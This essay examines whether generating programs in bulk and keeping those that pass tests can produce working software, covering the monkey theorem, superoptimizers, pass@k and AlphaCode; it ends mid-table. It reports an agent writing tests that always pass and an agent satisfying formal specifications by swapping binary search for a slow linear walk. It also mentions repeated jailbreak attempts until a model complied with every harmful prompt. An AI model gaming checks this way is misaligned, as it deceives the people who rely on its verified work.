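# Can many machines produce working software by generating programs in bulk and keeping those that pass tests?

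## What is the infinite-monkeys argument about software?

The infinite monkey theorem, a result in probability theory, states that a monkey pressing typewriter keys at random forever will almost surely (with probability 1) type any given text, including the complete works of Shakespeare. The French mathematician Émile Borel described a million typing monkeys in a 1913 article on statistical mechanics, but the idea is much older. Cicero doubted that letters thrown on the ground could ever form a single verse of the poet Ennius. Borel also wanted to illustrate something so improbable that nobody need expect it. The popular version draws the opposite lesson, that the text will eventually appear if the monkeys type for long enough.

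A computer program is also a text, so the same reasoning seems to apply. Enough machines writing enough programs will eventually write one that works, and tests will identify it. In *Livecoding #38*, the programmer Swizec argues that with good tests, infinite memory and infinite time, an engineer could generate random strings until one passed, and that string would be "The Code." Language models have since made a version of this practical. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), an early large study, found that the biggest models of the day could write short Python programs that passed every test on most of its benchmark problems, but only when the researchers generated many programs for each problem and had a machine check them all.

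### The theorem in two lines

Suppose that one attempt succeeds with probability p, and that attempts are independent of one another.

- One attempt fails with probability 1 − p.
- All of k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which tends to zero as k grows, for any p above zero.

The chance of success is the same whether one monkey makes k attempts or k monkeys make one attempt each, so many machines running briefly can replace one machine running for a long time.

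A monkey typing at random on a typewriter with 50 keys has a 1/50 chance of hitting the right key each time, so its chance of typing "banana" in six keystrokes is (1/50)^6, or 1 in 15,625,000,000. The probability that it has still not typed the word is 0.9999 after a million blocks of six keystrokes, about 0.53 after ten billion blocks, and about 0.0017 after a hundred billion.

The word turns up once the number of attempts is comparable to 1/p, but each additional letter multiplies 1/p by 50. In an experiment described in Scientific American's *The Mathematical Case for Monkeys Producing Shakespeare—Eventually*, data analyst Ergon Cugler de Moraes Silva generated random characters to try to reproduce a line from *Hamlet*. It took about 60 characters on average to produce "T" and about 345 million to produce "To be". He extrapolated that the full line, "To be, or not to be, that is the Question",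 would take 2.68 × 10^69 characters.

### Finitely many monkeys

Woodcock and Falletta (2024), in *A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem*, considered the theorem in a universe that ends. They imagined chimpanzees typing on 30-key keyboards, each pressing one key a second for a working life of a billion seconds (a little over 30 years). They assumed that the world's chimpanzee population would stay at its current level of about 200,000 until the heat death of the universe, in 10^100 years. With 30 keys, a text of L characters takes about 30^L keystrokes on average.

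| Target text | Average keystrokes needed | Chance in one chimpanzee's lifetime | Chance for all chimpanzees before the heat death |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bananas" | 2.2 × 10^10 | about 5% | practically 1 |
| "I chimp, therefore I am" | 9.4 × 10^33 | about 10^−25 | practically 1 |
| *Curious George* (about 1,800 words) | 10^15,155 | about 10^−15,146 | 6.4 × 10^−15,043 |
| All of Shakespeare (about 884,647 words) | 10^7,448,366 | about 10^−7,448,357 | 6.4 × 10^−7,448,254 |

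The probability of success drops sharply between the second and third rows, and the paper's assumptions let us calculate where. The chimpanzees would make about 6.4 × 10^112 keystrokes in total. That gives them a 97% chance of producing a particular text of 76 characters, an 11% chance at 77 characters, and less than half a percent at 78. Two hundred thousand chimpanzees typing until the end of the universe could therefore produce about one specified line of code, and thirty times as many could add only one more character. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Chimpanzees Could Never Randomly Type the Complete Works of Shakespeare, Study Finds*, Woodcock says that the infinite result is true but has "no relevance to our own universe".

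All of this assumes a typist who presses every key equally often. Kontoyiannis (2025), in *Shakespeare, Entropy and Educated Monkeys*, replaced this typist with a monkey that types at random but produces only statistically typical English. The wait then depends on the entropy rate of English, roughly the number of bits of uncertainty in each new character, which Kontoyiannis took to be 0.863. There are about 2^(0.863L) typical texts of L characters, all about equally likely, so each extra character multiplies the wait by about 1.8, compared with 27 for uniform typing on a keyboard of 26 letters and a space.

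The effect is enormous for short texts. The educated monkey needs a little over three hours to produce "To be or not to be", while the uniform typist needs 4.2 × 10^17 years. For the whole of *Hamlet*, the waits are 10^42,277 years and 10^232,784 years, both impossibly long. Better odds per character greatly increase the length of text that can be produced in a practical time, but they don't remove the limit.

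### How a language model writes a program

Kontoyiannis's figure of 0.863 bits came from an experiment with the language model Mistral 7B. Language models are educated typists of this kind. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the core of modern AI as "training a compressor" or, equivalently, a predictor, on a very large body of data. The predictor guesses the next token, which can be a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example "I really like chocolate". After "I really like", the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" and to every other possible next token.

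To get a program from such a model, a user supplies a description of the task. The model computes probabilities for the first token, and the software that runs the model picks one token at random according to those probabilities. The software appends that token to the text, and the process repeats until the model produces a marker that ends the text. One complete pass is called a sample. Because the picks are random, a second sample from the same description will usually be a different program. If the software always picked the most likely token, every sample would be the same. Programs sampled for the same task are called candidate programs.

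The probability that a language model generates a particular program is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token. Suppose a correct program has 100 tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.95. It would then generate that exact program about once in 170 samples. If the program is 400 characters long, a monkey at the 50-key typewriter would type it about once in 10^680 attempts. The 0.95 is invented, and real token probabilities vary a great deal with the task, but the example shows why the argument may not be absurd for language models, even though it is for monkeys.

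A single attempt can also include several rounds of revision. An agent is a language model that works in steps, running commands and reading the results before it continues. It can write a file, run the tests and use the error message to rewrite the file, whereas the monkeys get no feedback on a rejected page. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) used a simple loop of this sort in *A benchmark for vericoding*. A model wrote a program together with a proof that the program was correct, a proof checker examined both, and any error messages went back to the model for another try, usually up to five tries in all. The formula (1 − p)^k applies to separate runs that start afresh, with p as the chance that a whole run succeeds. It does not apply to the steps within a run, because each step depends on the ones before it.

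### Two claims, one theorem

The infinite-monkeys argument about software claims that a large enough set of candidate programs contains one that works, and that a filter can find it. A filter, which papers often call a "verifier", is whatever accepts or rejects a candidate program. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) calls the corresponding properties coverage and precision.

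The theorem supports the claim that generating programs in bulk will eventually produce a working one, if the budget is unlimited. Brown and colleagues note that any model that gives every sequence a probability above zero will solve every problem with unlimited samples, but that repeated sampling is practical only if it works on a feasible budget. Most of the public dispute is about this claim. Diehl, in *The Stochastic Code Monkey Theorem*, calls it "a fanciful exaggeration" that enough chips and "parallel stochastic code monkeys" could match the best programmers alive. Ayende, in *The 'Million AI Monkeys' Hypothesis & Real-World Projects*, disputes that AI can simply rewrite any open-source project. Davis (2022), in *A short comment on AlphaCode*, guessed that a 200-line program might take 10^60 samples.

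The theorem doesn't support the claim about the filter, however many programs the machines generate. Shakespeare's text already exists, so anyone with a copy can check a monkey's page against it letter by letter, without error. Nobody has a copy of the program the machines are looking for, and the search would be unnecessary if someone did. Letter-by-letter comparison would be the wrong method anyway, since countless different texts are correct programs for the same task. This makes a correct program easier to find, but it doesn't explain how to recognise one. The blogger mpreston also sees recognition as the monkeys' real problem, writing in *a thousand monkeys with a compiler* that "nobody is reading the pages."

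DeepMind built AlphaCode, the system Davis was writing about, for programming contests. It generated up to a million candidate programs for a problem, then discarded almost all of them by testing them on sample inputs for which the contest organisers had supplied the correct outputs. Davis estimated that without those examples its success rate would have dropped by a factor of about 100. Most software has no contest organiser to supply such examples. In February 2026, Simon Willison asked on his weblog how people can know that software works if they write none of the code. He was discussing StrongDM, a company whose AI team had adopted the rule "no hand-coded software". Agents can write tests as well, but an agent can also write a test that passes no matter what the program does.

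### A sorting function and three tests

For example, the task might be to write a function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the same numbers in increasing order. That description is a specification, meaning a statement, complete or not, of what the program should do. Bursuc and colleagues use the word only for a statement in a formal language that lists the conditions a function must satisfy, so that a machine can check a proof against it.

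A test suite is a set of inputs with checks on the program's output or behaviour. Take these three inputs:

- [3, 1, 2]
- [5, 5, 1]
- [], the empty list

Each test checks that the output is in order, meaning that no number is larger than the one after it. The filter accepts a candidate program if it passes all three tests.

A function that ignores its input and always returns the empty list passes all three tests without sorting anything. An empty list counts as in order because it contains no number that is larger than the next. The function is a false positive, a wrong program that the filter accepts.

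The check left out half of the task. *Loop invariants* (2012) gives the usual formal specification of sorting, which has two conditions: the output must be in increasing order, and it must be a permutation of the input, with every element occurring as many times as it did before. Under both conditions the empty-list function fails on [3, 1, 2] and on [5, 5, 1]. (It still passes the third test, where the empty list happens to be the right answer.)

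Even the wording of the second condition needs care. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) gives a simpler definition of a permutation for lists without repeated elements, which requires only that whatever occurs in one list also occurs in the other. If that definition were applied to [5, 5, 1], which has a repeated element, a function that returned [1, 5] would pass despite dropping a 5.

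Filters also produce false negatives, which are correct programs that they reject. Suppose the tester writes out the exact answers but mistypes the second one as [1, 5]. Every correct sorting function returns [1, 5, 5] and fails, so generating more candidates would not help.

With the original check, more candidates would not help much either. In Python, the body of the empty-list function, "return []", has nine characters. The shortest correct solution, "return sorted(xs)", calls the language's built-in sorting routine and has 17. Random typing on a 50-key typewriter therefore produces the shorter text 50^8, or about 39 trillion, times as often. The theorem guarantees that machines running forever will produce both functions, but a search that stops at the first program to pass the tests would almost certainly stop at the wrong one. A language model is far more likely to write the correct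 function, but that advantage comes from its training.

Tests that give the exact correct answers rule out the empty-list function, but they still pass a program that stores those three answers, returns them for the three test inputs, and returns nonsense for every other list. That program is a finite text too, so an endless supply of candidates contains it.

A careful formal specification narrows the gap, but people and models write specifications too, and they leave things out. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of the formal specifications they had translated between languages, they found a handful that a trivial program could satisfy. In some cases the translation had lost a condition, and in others the human author had never written it down. *Vero* (2026), a study of whether AI agents can build formally verified software, describes a subtler omission. An agent running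 GPT-5.5 had to write a version of a Python library of sorted containers and prove that its code met 49 formal specifications. It met all 49, but it replaced the library's binary search with a plain walk through the list, which was easier to prove things about. Finding an item among a million can now take up to a million steps, where binary search needs about twenty. The proof checker accepted the code because the specifications covered what the containers return but not how long they take.

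## How many attempts would a working program take?

Tests can find a correct program only if the candidates include one, and typing characters uniformly at random almost never produces one. Suppose each character is drawn from the 95 printable characters of ASCII, the basic character set of English-language computing, and the target is one particular program of 100 characters. The chance of typing it in one attempt is 95^−100, or about 1.7 × 10^−198. A machine trying a billion billion texts every second since the Big Bang would have tried only about 4 × 10^35 by now.

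That figure is for one exact text, though, and someone who wants a sorting function doesn't care which text does the sorting.

### Many texts compute the same function

Renaming variables gives the most obvious alternative versions of a program. If a program has five variables with single-letter names, and upper and lower case count as different, there are about 312 million ways to name them. Accepting any of these versions improves the odds by a factor of about 10^8, which is small compared with 10^198.

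Comments help much more. Python ignores everything on a line after a # sign, so adding a # and any 82 characters to the 17-character solution to the sorting task, "return sorted(xs)", always gives a correct 100-character program. There are 95^82 such texts, so a random 100-character text is one of them with probability 95^−18, or about 1 in 4 × 10^35. The machine that has been running since the Big Bang would have had about two chances in three of finding one.

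The odds in this example depend on the length of the short solution, not on the 100 characters. The solution is so short because it can call a sorting routine that Python's developers had already written. A task with no ready-made routine needs a longer program, and each extra character makes the search 95 times as long.

In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) tested close variants of 22 working programs, which together had more than 150,000 lines of code and 23,151 tests. They made the variants by randomly deleting a piece of code, copying a piece to another place, or swapping two pieces. On average, 36.8% of the variants gave the same test results as the original program, and the lowest figure was 21.2%.

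Some of the changes were harmless because they didn't affect the output. Quicksort, for example, splits a list in two and sorts each part, and swapping the order in which it sorts the parts gives a different program with the same result. Other mutations may have broken something that no test checked. Schulte and colleagues call a mutation "neutral" if the program still passes its tests, and they acknowledge that a neutral variant may not meet the original specification. But they found that the share of neutral mutations had little to do with how much of the program the tests covered, which suggests that weak tests don't account for all of the neutral mutations.

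The result suggests that working programs have many working neighbours, so a search that starts near one and makes small changes has far better odds than a search through all possible texts. It doesn't make random typing more promising, because the mutations only rearranged code that programmers had written, in programs that already worked. Even then, if each mutation had a 36.8% chance of being neutral, independently of the others, a program would survive ten of them only about once in 22,000 tries.

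### Searching for short programs

Researchers began using computers to search for programs in the 1950s. They searched through machine instructions, a processor's elementary steps, and so avoided most texts that aren't programs. The Harvard Crimson reported in January 1958 that Richard Friedberg, a second-year medical student, had spent the previous summer running such an experiment at IBM. On an IBM 704 he simulated a small machine called Herman, along with a "teacher" and a "learner". He wanted to know whether a machine could find its own method for a task without trying an astronomical number of methods.

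The procedure in Friedberg's 1958 paper tried many programs and, for each location in the program, chose the instruction that had most often accompanied a successful result. He reported "limited success". One difficulty is that an instruction is rarely right or wrong by itself. For example, "add one" in the third location may be essential in one program and ruin another.

Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959), in *A Learning Machine*, ran comparisons without the scores and found that scoring could help. They also found it helpful to divide a problem into parts and deal with them in order of difficulty. Minsky (1961), in *Steps toward Artificial Intelligence*, wrote more generally that searching a large space of attempts usually leads to "an enormously inefficient process", which pattern recognition could often improve.

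*Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) describes an exhaustive search that uses no learning. The superoptimizer takes a short machine-language program that already works and looks for the shortest program that does the same job. It generates every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on, until one matches the original program's behavior.

The speed of the filter determined how long a program the search could find. The first version reduced each candidate to a formula in Boolean logic and compared that with the formula for the original program. It checked about 40 candidates a second, enough for programs of up to three instructions. Massalin then switched to tests, running each candidate on a few inputs and comparing its outputs with the original's. The rate rose to 50,000 a second, and the superoptimizer could reach programs of 12 instructions in several hours on a 16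 MHz computer.

One of the superoptimizer's targets was the sign function, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. A C compiler produced nine instructions for it, and clever programmers could write it in six. The superoptimizer found a four-instruction version without the conditional jumps that a programmer would normally use. The first three test inputs, −1000, 0 and 456, quickly eliminated programs that always give the same answer, programs whose answers all have the same sign, and programs that return their input. Any program that passed then had to be right on every whole number from −1024 to 1024.

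Cox (2008), in *Superoptimizer*, says the method works by "sheer dumb luck". He adds that the sequences that pass are usually correct, though not guaranteed to be, and that a person can check them by analysis. Massalin checked them by hand and had yet to find a wrong one. But the superoptimizer started with a working program that could supply the right answer for any input, an advantage most software projects lack.

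The work still grew exponentially with length. If "several hours" meant five, the superoptimizer tested about 900 million candidates to reach 12 instructions, so each additional instruction multiplied the work by five to six. Keeping the factor that low required a restricted search. Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken note in *Stochastic Superoptimization* (2012) that Massalin used only 10 to 15 kinds of instruction, whereas the 64-bit x86 processors they worked with have nearly 400. With 400 kinds, there are about 4 × 10^28 possible sequences of eleven instructions, before counting the choice of registers, the slots that hold the numbers.

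The STOKE system keeps one current program and proposes random changes to it, rather than trying every candidate. It scores each changed program by counting the wrong output bits on a set of test inputs, then adding penalties for crashes and an estimate of the running time. Lower scores are better. STOKE always accepts a change that lowers the score, and accepts one that raises it by d with probability e^(−βd), where β is a constant. If β were 0.1, a change that added ten wrong bits would have a 37% chance of acceptance, and one that added fifty would have less than 1%. Accepting some harmful changes lets the search move on from a program that no single change can improve.

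Counting wrong bits gives a candidate partial credit for being almost right, which can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Guessing a 64-bit number takes about 9 × 10^18 attempts on average if the guesser learns only whether each guess is right. It takes at most 65 if the guesser learns how many bits are wrong, because they can flip one bit at a time and keep the flips that help. Programs are harder to guess than numbers, since changing one instruction can alter many output bits at once.

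Schkufza and colleagues tried STOKE on a multiplication routine from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. It started from a 116-line version compiled without optimisation and found one with 11 instructions. This ran 1.6 times as fast as gcc's fully optimised version and slightly faster than the version experts had written by hand. A formal checker then verified that the new version was equivalent to the original. Formal checking was too slow to use at every step, at well under 100 candidates a second. STOKE handles only programs without loops, and like the superoptimizer it needs a working program to imitate.

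STOKE chose its changes without information about which kinds tended to help. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) proposed training the system to favour the changes most likely to lead to a good program within a fixed number of steps.

### What a language model changes

A language model rarely produces the nonsense that makes up nearly all random text. A token is acceptable if the program can still be completed correctly after it. If each token is acceptable with probability q, given that all the earlier ones were, a 200-token program is correct with probability q^200. That is about 7 in 10 billion at q = 0.9 and about 1 in 440 at q = 0.97.

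| Chance that each token is acceptable | Average attempts for 200 tokens | Average attempts for 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.4 billion | 3 × 10^91 |
| 0.97 | 442 | 3 × 10^26 |
| 0.99 | 7.5 | 540 million |
| 0.999 | 1.2 | 7.4 |

A program ten times as long takes about the same number of attempts if the error rate per token is ten times lower. Without that improvement, a model that needs a few hundred attempts for a short program has no realistic chance of writing a long one in a single pass.

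Some tokens are harder to get right than others, however. A program of 200 tokens, each with a 0.97 chance of being right, has about the same chance of being entirely right as one with 190 certain tokens and ten that each have a 0.54 chance. A long program made up mostly of routine code may therefore be easier to generate than a short one with several hard choices.

The closest thing to a public measurement of q is the figures that Pachocki published in November 2026, when he proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress in AI. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which Raschka explains is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A log-perplexity of 0.76, for example, corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.76, or about 0.47, per token.

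OpenAI's figures give the log-perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same held-out sample from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

These small numbers add up because they apply to every token. A fall of 0.022 makes a typical 200-token passage of that code about 80 times as likely, since e^(0.022 × 200) is about 81. A fall of 0.156 makes it about 35 trillion times as likely.

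The number of attempts needed for a working program has not fallen by anything like that factor. Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts the exact text of the sample, including variable names and the wording of comments. At a probability of 0.47 per token, a model would reproduce a particular 200-token passage about once in 10^66 samples. Yet models routinely write correct programs of that length, because many different texts are acceptable. The chance of an acceptable token must therefore be much higher than log-perplexity alone suggests, but OpenAI's figures don't measure how much higher.

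They also leave out much of what makes a model good at programming. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) says the measure covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differed little on it, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them must have come from later training and from teaching models to reason before they answer. The large gains in prediction began with GPT-5.3. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement. The post doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small. Comparisons between companies are even harder, because their models divide text into different tokens and learn from different data.

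### Davis's estimate

Davis based his 2022 estimate on a much weaker model, AlphaCode, which needed a million samples per problem to solve 34% of its problems, with programs of about 20 lines. He thought it reasonable to expect the number of samples to grow exponentially with the length of the program, though he added that nobody could be sure without testing it. A 200-line program, the size of a standard assignment in a second-year computer science class, has ten 20-line stretches. If each stretch comes out right once in a million samples, all ten come out right together once in (10^6)^10, or 10^60, samples.

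AI agents have since written programs of thousands of lines without drawing 10^60 samples. One is a C compiler that Anthropic's Claude agents built part by part. Davis's multiplication is correct, but it assumes that the model doesn't change and that the whole program must be right in a single draw, with no help from earlier failures.

A better model needs far fewer samples, so an estimate for one model is a very poor guide to the next. One success in a million over 20 lines is equivalent to a 50% chance of getting each line right. At 90% per line, a 200-line program would take 1.4 billion samples on average, and at 97% it would take 442. The number still grows exponentially with program length, and at 97% per line a 2,000-line program would take about 3 × 10^26 samples.

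Feedback can also reduce the number of attempts, even for an agent that isn't very good at repair. If each line has a 97% chance of being correct, a 200-line draft contains six wrong lines on average. A system that throws away every imperfect draft would need about 442 drafts to get a correct one. An agent that can locate the errors and repair them one at a time needs about six successful repairs, which takes about twelve tries if only half of its repairs work. The repair estimates assume that error messages lead to the right line and that repairs don't break anything else, and neither is always true of real programs.

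### Testing the parts separately

Suppose a program has ten parts and a model gets each part right one time in ten. If the model must write all ten parts before anyone can test them, the whole program is right once in 10^10 attempts. If each part has its own test, the machines can keep the first version that passes and move on to the next part. Each part then takes ten attempts on average, so the whole program takes 100. Each of these attempts is only a tenth of a program, so the machines generate about as much code as in ten complete programs.

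If a program has n parts and each part has a chance p of being correct in any sample, getting all of them right in the same sample takes (1/p)^n samples on average, while generating and testing each part separately takes n/p. By Davis's figures, ten 20-line parts that each succeed once in a million samples would take 10^60 samples together and ten million separately.

Massalin had used the same method in 1987. The longest program the superoptimizer produced has 18 instructions and converts an eight-digit number from a format that stores each decimal digit separately into ordinary binary. If each additional instruction multiplied the search time by five to six, searching for the whole program at once would have taken about 17 years. The superoptimizer found it in three pieces, of six, eight and four instructions, which at the same rate would take less than a minute.

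But someone has to choose the parts. Massalin started with the two-digit conversion, and went on to four and eight digits after seeing how short the answer was. Each part also needs its own specification and test, and some parts produce nothing testable until other parts are in place. If five of the ten parts in the example could only be tested together, those five would take 100,000 draws and the other five would take 50. The largest block that has to be tested as a whole therefore takes almost all of the draws.

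Parts that pass their own tests must also fit together. One function may return a distance in metres to another that expects feet, although each meets its own specification. Even if all the parts fit together, errors that the tests miss accumulate. If 1% of the parts that pass their tests are wrong, a program of ten parts is entirely correct about 90% of the time, but a program of 1,000 parts is entirely correct only about once in 23,000. Testing parts separately keeps the number of attempts from growing exponentially with the program's length, but each test has to be more reliable as the number of parts grows.

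A search that improves one small piece at a time also cannot reach some programs. According to Schkufza and colleagues, no series of short replacements would turn gcc's version of the OpenSSL routine into the one that STOKE found. The gcc version does four smaller multiplications and combines the results, while STOKE's does the whole multiplication with a single instruction.

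## How much does more sampling help a language model?

Researchers measure a language model's chance of success by generating many samples for each task in a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with tests, and counting how many pass. They usually report the result as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples passes the tests, averaged over the tasks.

### Calculating pass@k

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, generated 200 samples per task and calculated how often a smaller random selection from them would have included a success. For pass@3, the result depends less on chance than if they had drawn only three samples per task and checked whether any passed.

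Suppose that c of n samples pass. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of the n samples, and C(n − c, k) of those choices contain only failures. The estimate for the task is therefore:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If 2 of 10 samples pass, 56 of the 120 possible sets of three samples contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53.

A shortcut is to take 2/10 as the chance of success and calculate 1 − 0.8^3, which is about 0.49. Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased. Its estimates are too low on average, because overestimating the chance of success raises the result by less than an equal underestimate lowers it.

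"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" reports pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k samples, for Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code. On 164 short, hand-written Python problems, the largest version solved 28.8% with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. The chance of success per sample varied widely between problems. If it had been 28.8% for every problem, 100 samples would have solved practically all of them. For three problems printed in the paper, the chances were 90%, 17% and 0.5%. Ten samples would almost certainly solve the first, but would have an 84% chance of solving the second and a 5% chance of solving the third. Even 100 samples would fail on the third about 61% of the time.

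Pass@k assumes that the user has the tests and can keep whichever sample passes them. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample, and 77.5% when Chen and colleagues used the tests to choose among 100. When they instead chose the sample whose tokens had the highest average probability under the model, it solved only 44.5%.

More samples help only if they differ from one another. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. For one of the smaller Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for 100, since a large set benefits more from variety.

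### AlphaCode's million samples

AlphaCode used the same approach on a far larger scale. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, allowed it ten submissions per problem, because programming contests penalise wrong submissions. It therefore had to reduce as many as a million candidate programs to ten, in four steps:

1. **Sampling.** A language model trained on code from GitHub and then on contest problems wrote half of the candidates in Python and half in C++. To make them more varied, the prompts included randomly chosen topics and difficulty ratings.
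2. **Filtering.** The example tests in the problem statement eliminated about 99% of the candidates, but could still leave tens of thousands. For about 10% of the problems, no candidate passed.
3. **Clustering.** A second model made up new test inputs. Nobody had supplied the right outputs for these, but AlphaCode could still compare the candidates with one another, and it grouped those that gave identical outputs.
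4. **Submission.** AlphaCode submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group. Correct programs tend to agree with one another, whereas programs can be wrong in many different ways.

On 117 validation problems, the best system solved 21.0% with 1,000 samples per problem, 26.2% with 10,000, 31.8% with 100,000 and 34.2% with a million. When Li and colleagues checked 50 accepted programs by hand, about 4% were wrong. In ten simulated contests, each with more than 5,000 participants, AlphaCode finished on average in the top 54.3%, slightly below the middle.

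Taking a thousand times as many samples therefore added about 13 percentage points. Using a larger model was more efficient. Without clustering, a model with 1.1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) solved 24.2% of the problems with a million samples per problem, while one with 41 billion solved 23.9% with only 10,000. The larger model has about 37 times as many parameters, so each sample takes more computing, but it needed only a hundredth as many samples.

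### Weak models with many attempts

Brown and colleagues tested repeated sampling more broadly, on school and competition mathematics, formal proofs, programming contests and bug fixing. For each problem, they drew independent samples from a single prompt, 10,000 of them in most of the experiments.

| Model | Tasks | Solved with one sample | Solved with many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite (bug fixing) | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) |
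| Gemma-2B | CodeContests (programming contests) | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 samples) |
| Eight Pythia models | CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000 samples) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 samples) |

SWE-bench Lite consists of real issues from GitHub, the code-hosting site. Each sample was a full run by an agent that searched the project's code and edited a file. With 250 attempts at each issue, a much weaker model solved a larger share of them than the best system at the time, which solved 43% in one attempt.

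The Pythia models solved none of the contest problems, which shows that a feasible number of samples can be useless if the model is bad enough at the task. Their chance of success may not have been exactly zero, since a problem that each sample has a 1 in 100,000 chance of solving would remain unsolved after 10,000 samples about nine times in ten. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. The success of the tiny Pythia-160M at mathematics may be partly due to the scoring, which considered only the final answer. A model can guess a short answer much more easily than a program that gives the right output on every test.

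The 56% on SWE-bench Lite counts every issue for which any of the 250 attempts passed the benchmark's tests. Someone without those tests would still have to find the right attempt, which can be hard. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 100 to 10,000 samples per problem on the mathematics benchmark MATH, the share of problems with at least one correct sample rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. The methods for selecting an answer were majority voting and scoring by another model, and the success rate of the most improved method rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Majority voting cannot select a correct answer that appears once in a thousand samples.

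### Why the gains slow down

Brown and colleagues found that a simple formula often fits the results. If c is the share of tasks solved with k samples, then:

c ≈ exp(−a / k^b)

The constants a and b depend on the model and the benchmark. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on CodeContests, a is 3.88 and b is 0.11. The formula then predicts that the model solves about 2% of problems with one sample per problem, 10% with 100 and 24% with 10,000. If it continued to hold, the model would need around six million samples per problem to solve half of them. The fit is approximate, and it was noticeably worse for formal proofs.

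This slow improvement is surprising, because if each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes Brown and colleagues' data on 128 mathematics problems. The failure rate fell exponentially on each problem, and the slower curve appeared only when the results were averaged over the problems.

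Suppose a benchmark's tasks have chances of success spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that k samples all fail on a task is (1 − p)^k, which averages 1/(k + 1) over these values of p, so 9 samples leave 10% of the tasks unsolved and 99 leave 1%. If every task had a chance of one half instead, 9 samples would leave only 0.2% unsolved, and 99 would leave almost none. Both benchmarks have the same pass@1, but extra samples help less on the first because its easy tasks are soon solved and the remaining ones are increasingly hard.

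After k samples, most of the unsolved tasks are those that a single sample has a chance below roughly 1/k of solving. So if the share of tasks with a chance below x is proportional to x^b for small x, the share still unsolved falls in proportion to 1/k^b. This power law is nearly the same as Brown and colleagues' formula when few tasks remain unsolved. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a distribution of this kind near zero produces the power law and that, under mild conditions, no other kind does.

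They also found a case where the power law fails in the way their explanation predicts. Researchers used 159 harmful prompts in repeated attempts at jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. Llama 3 8B complied with every prompt within the permitted number of attempts. Because no group of nearly impossible prompts held the average down, the success rate rose faster than a power law.

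The benchmark's curve is therefore not much help to someone who wants one particular program. If each sample has a 1 in 50 chance of solving that task, the first success will take 50 samples on average. If the chance is 1 in a billion, the first 10,000 samples will almost certainly all fail, and those failures won't show whether another 10,000 are worth generating.

### Better attempts or more of them

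OpenAI entered a system similar to AlphaCode in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the system, o1-ioi, which used a model trained to reason at length before answering. The contest divides each problem into subtasks, and o1-ioi generated 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask. It grouped the programs by their outputs on test inputs the model had written, ranked the groups, and made up to 50 submissions per problem, the same limit as human contestants.

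The system scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Random choices from the same candidates would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have scored 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. It therefore missed gold because it couldn't reliably identify the good programs it had already generated.

OpenAI later ran a newer model, o3, on the same problems, and it scored 395.64 with only 50 submissions per problem. o3 still generated many samples, 1,024 for each problem, but that was about a tenth of what o1-ioi had generated for each subtask. The selection was also much simpler. OpenAI submitted the 50 samples on which the model had used the most computing, without grouping samples or ranking them by other criteria.

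o3 now did some of the checking within each attempt. When a solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a second, slower but simpler program, ran both programs on small inputs, and compared the outputs. But o3 also had more training than o1-ioi, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from checking.

On the contest site Codeforces, o1-ioi had a rating of 1807 with no selection among its candidate programs. Rejecting candidates that failed the public tests raised this to 2092, and the full selection procedure raised it to 2214. o3, a better model, had a rating of 2724. Its 510-point lead over the full o1-ioi system was larger than the 407 points o1-ioi gained from filtering and ranking.

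A few months later, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, nevertheless used mass sampling to get a gold-medal score from gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. Their system, NVIDIA's GenCluster, generated 5,000 candidates for each subtask of the 2025 contest and grouped them by their outputs on 100 test inputs. It then held a tournament between representatives of different groups, in which the model chose the better program in each pair.

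The method of selection made an enormous difference, even though the candidates were the same in every case:

| How the system chose its submissions | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
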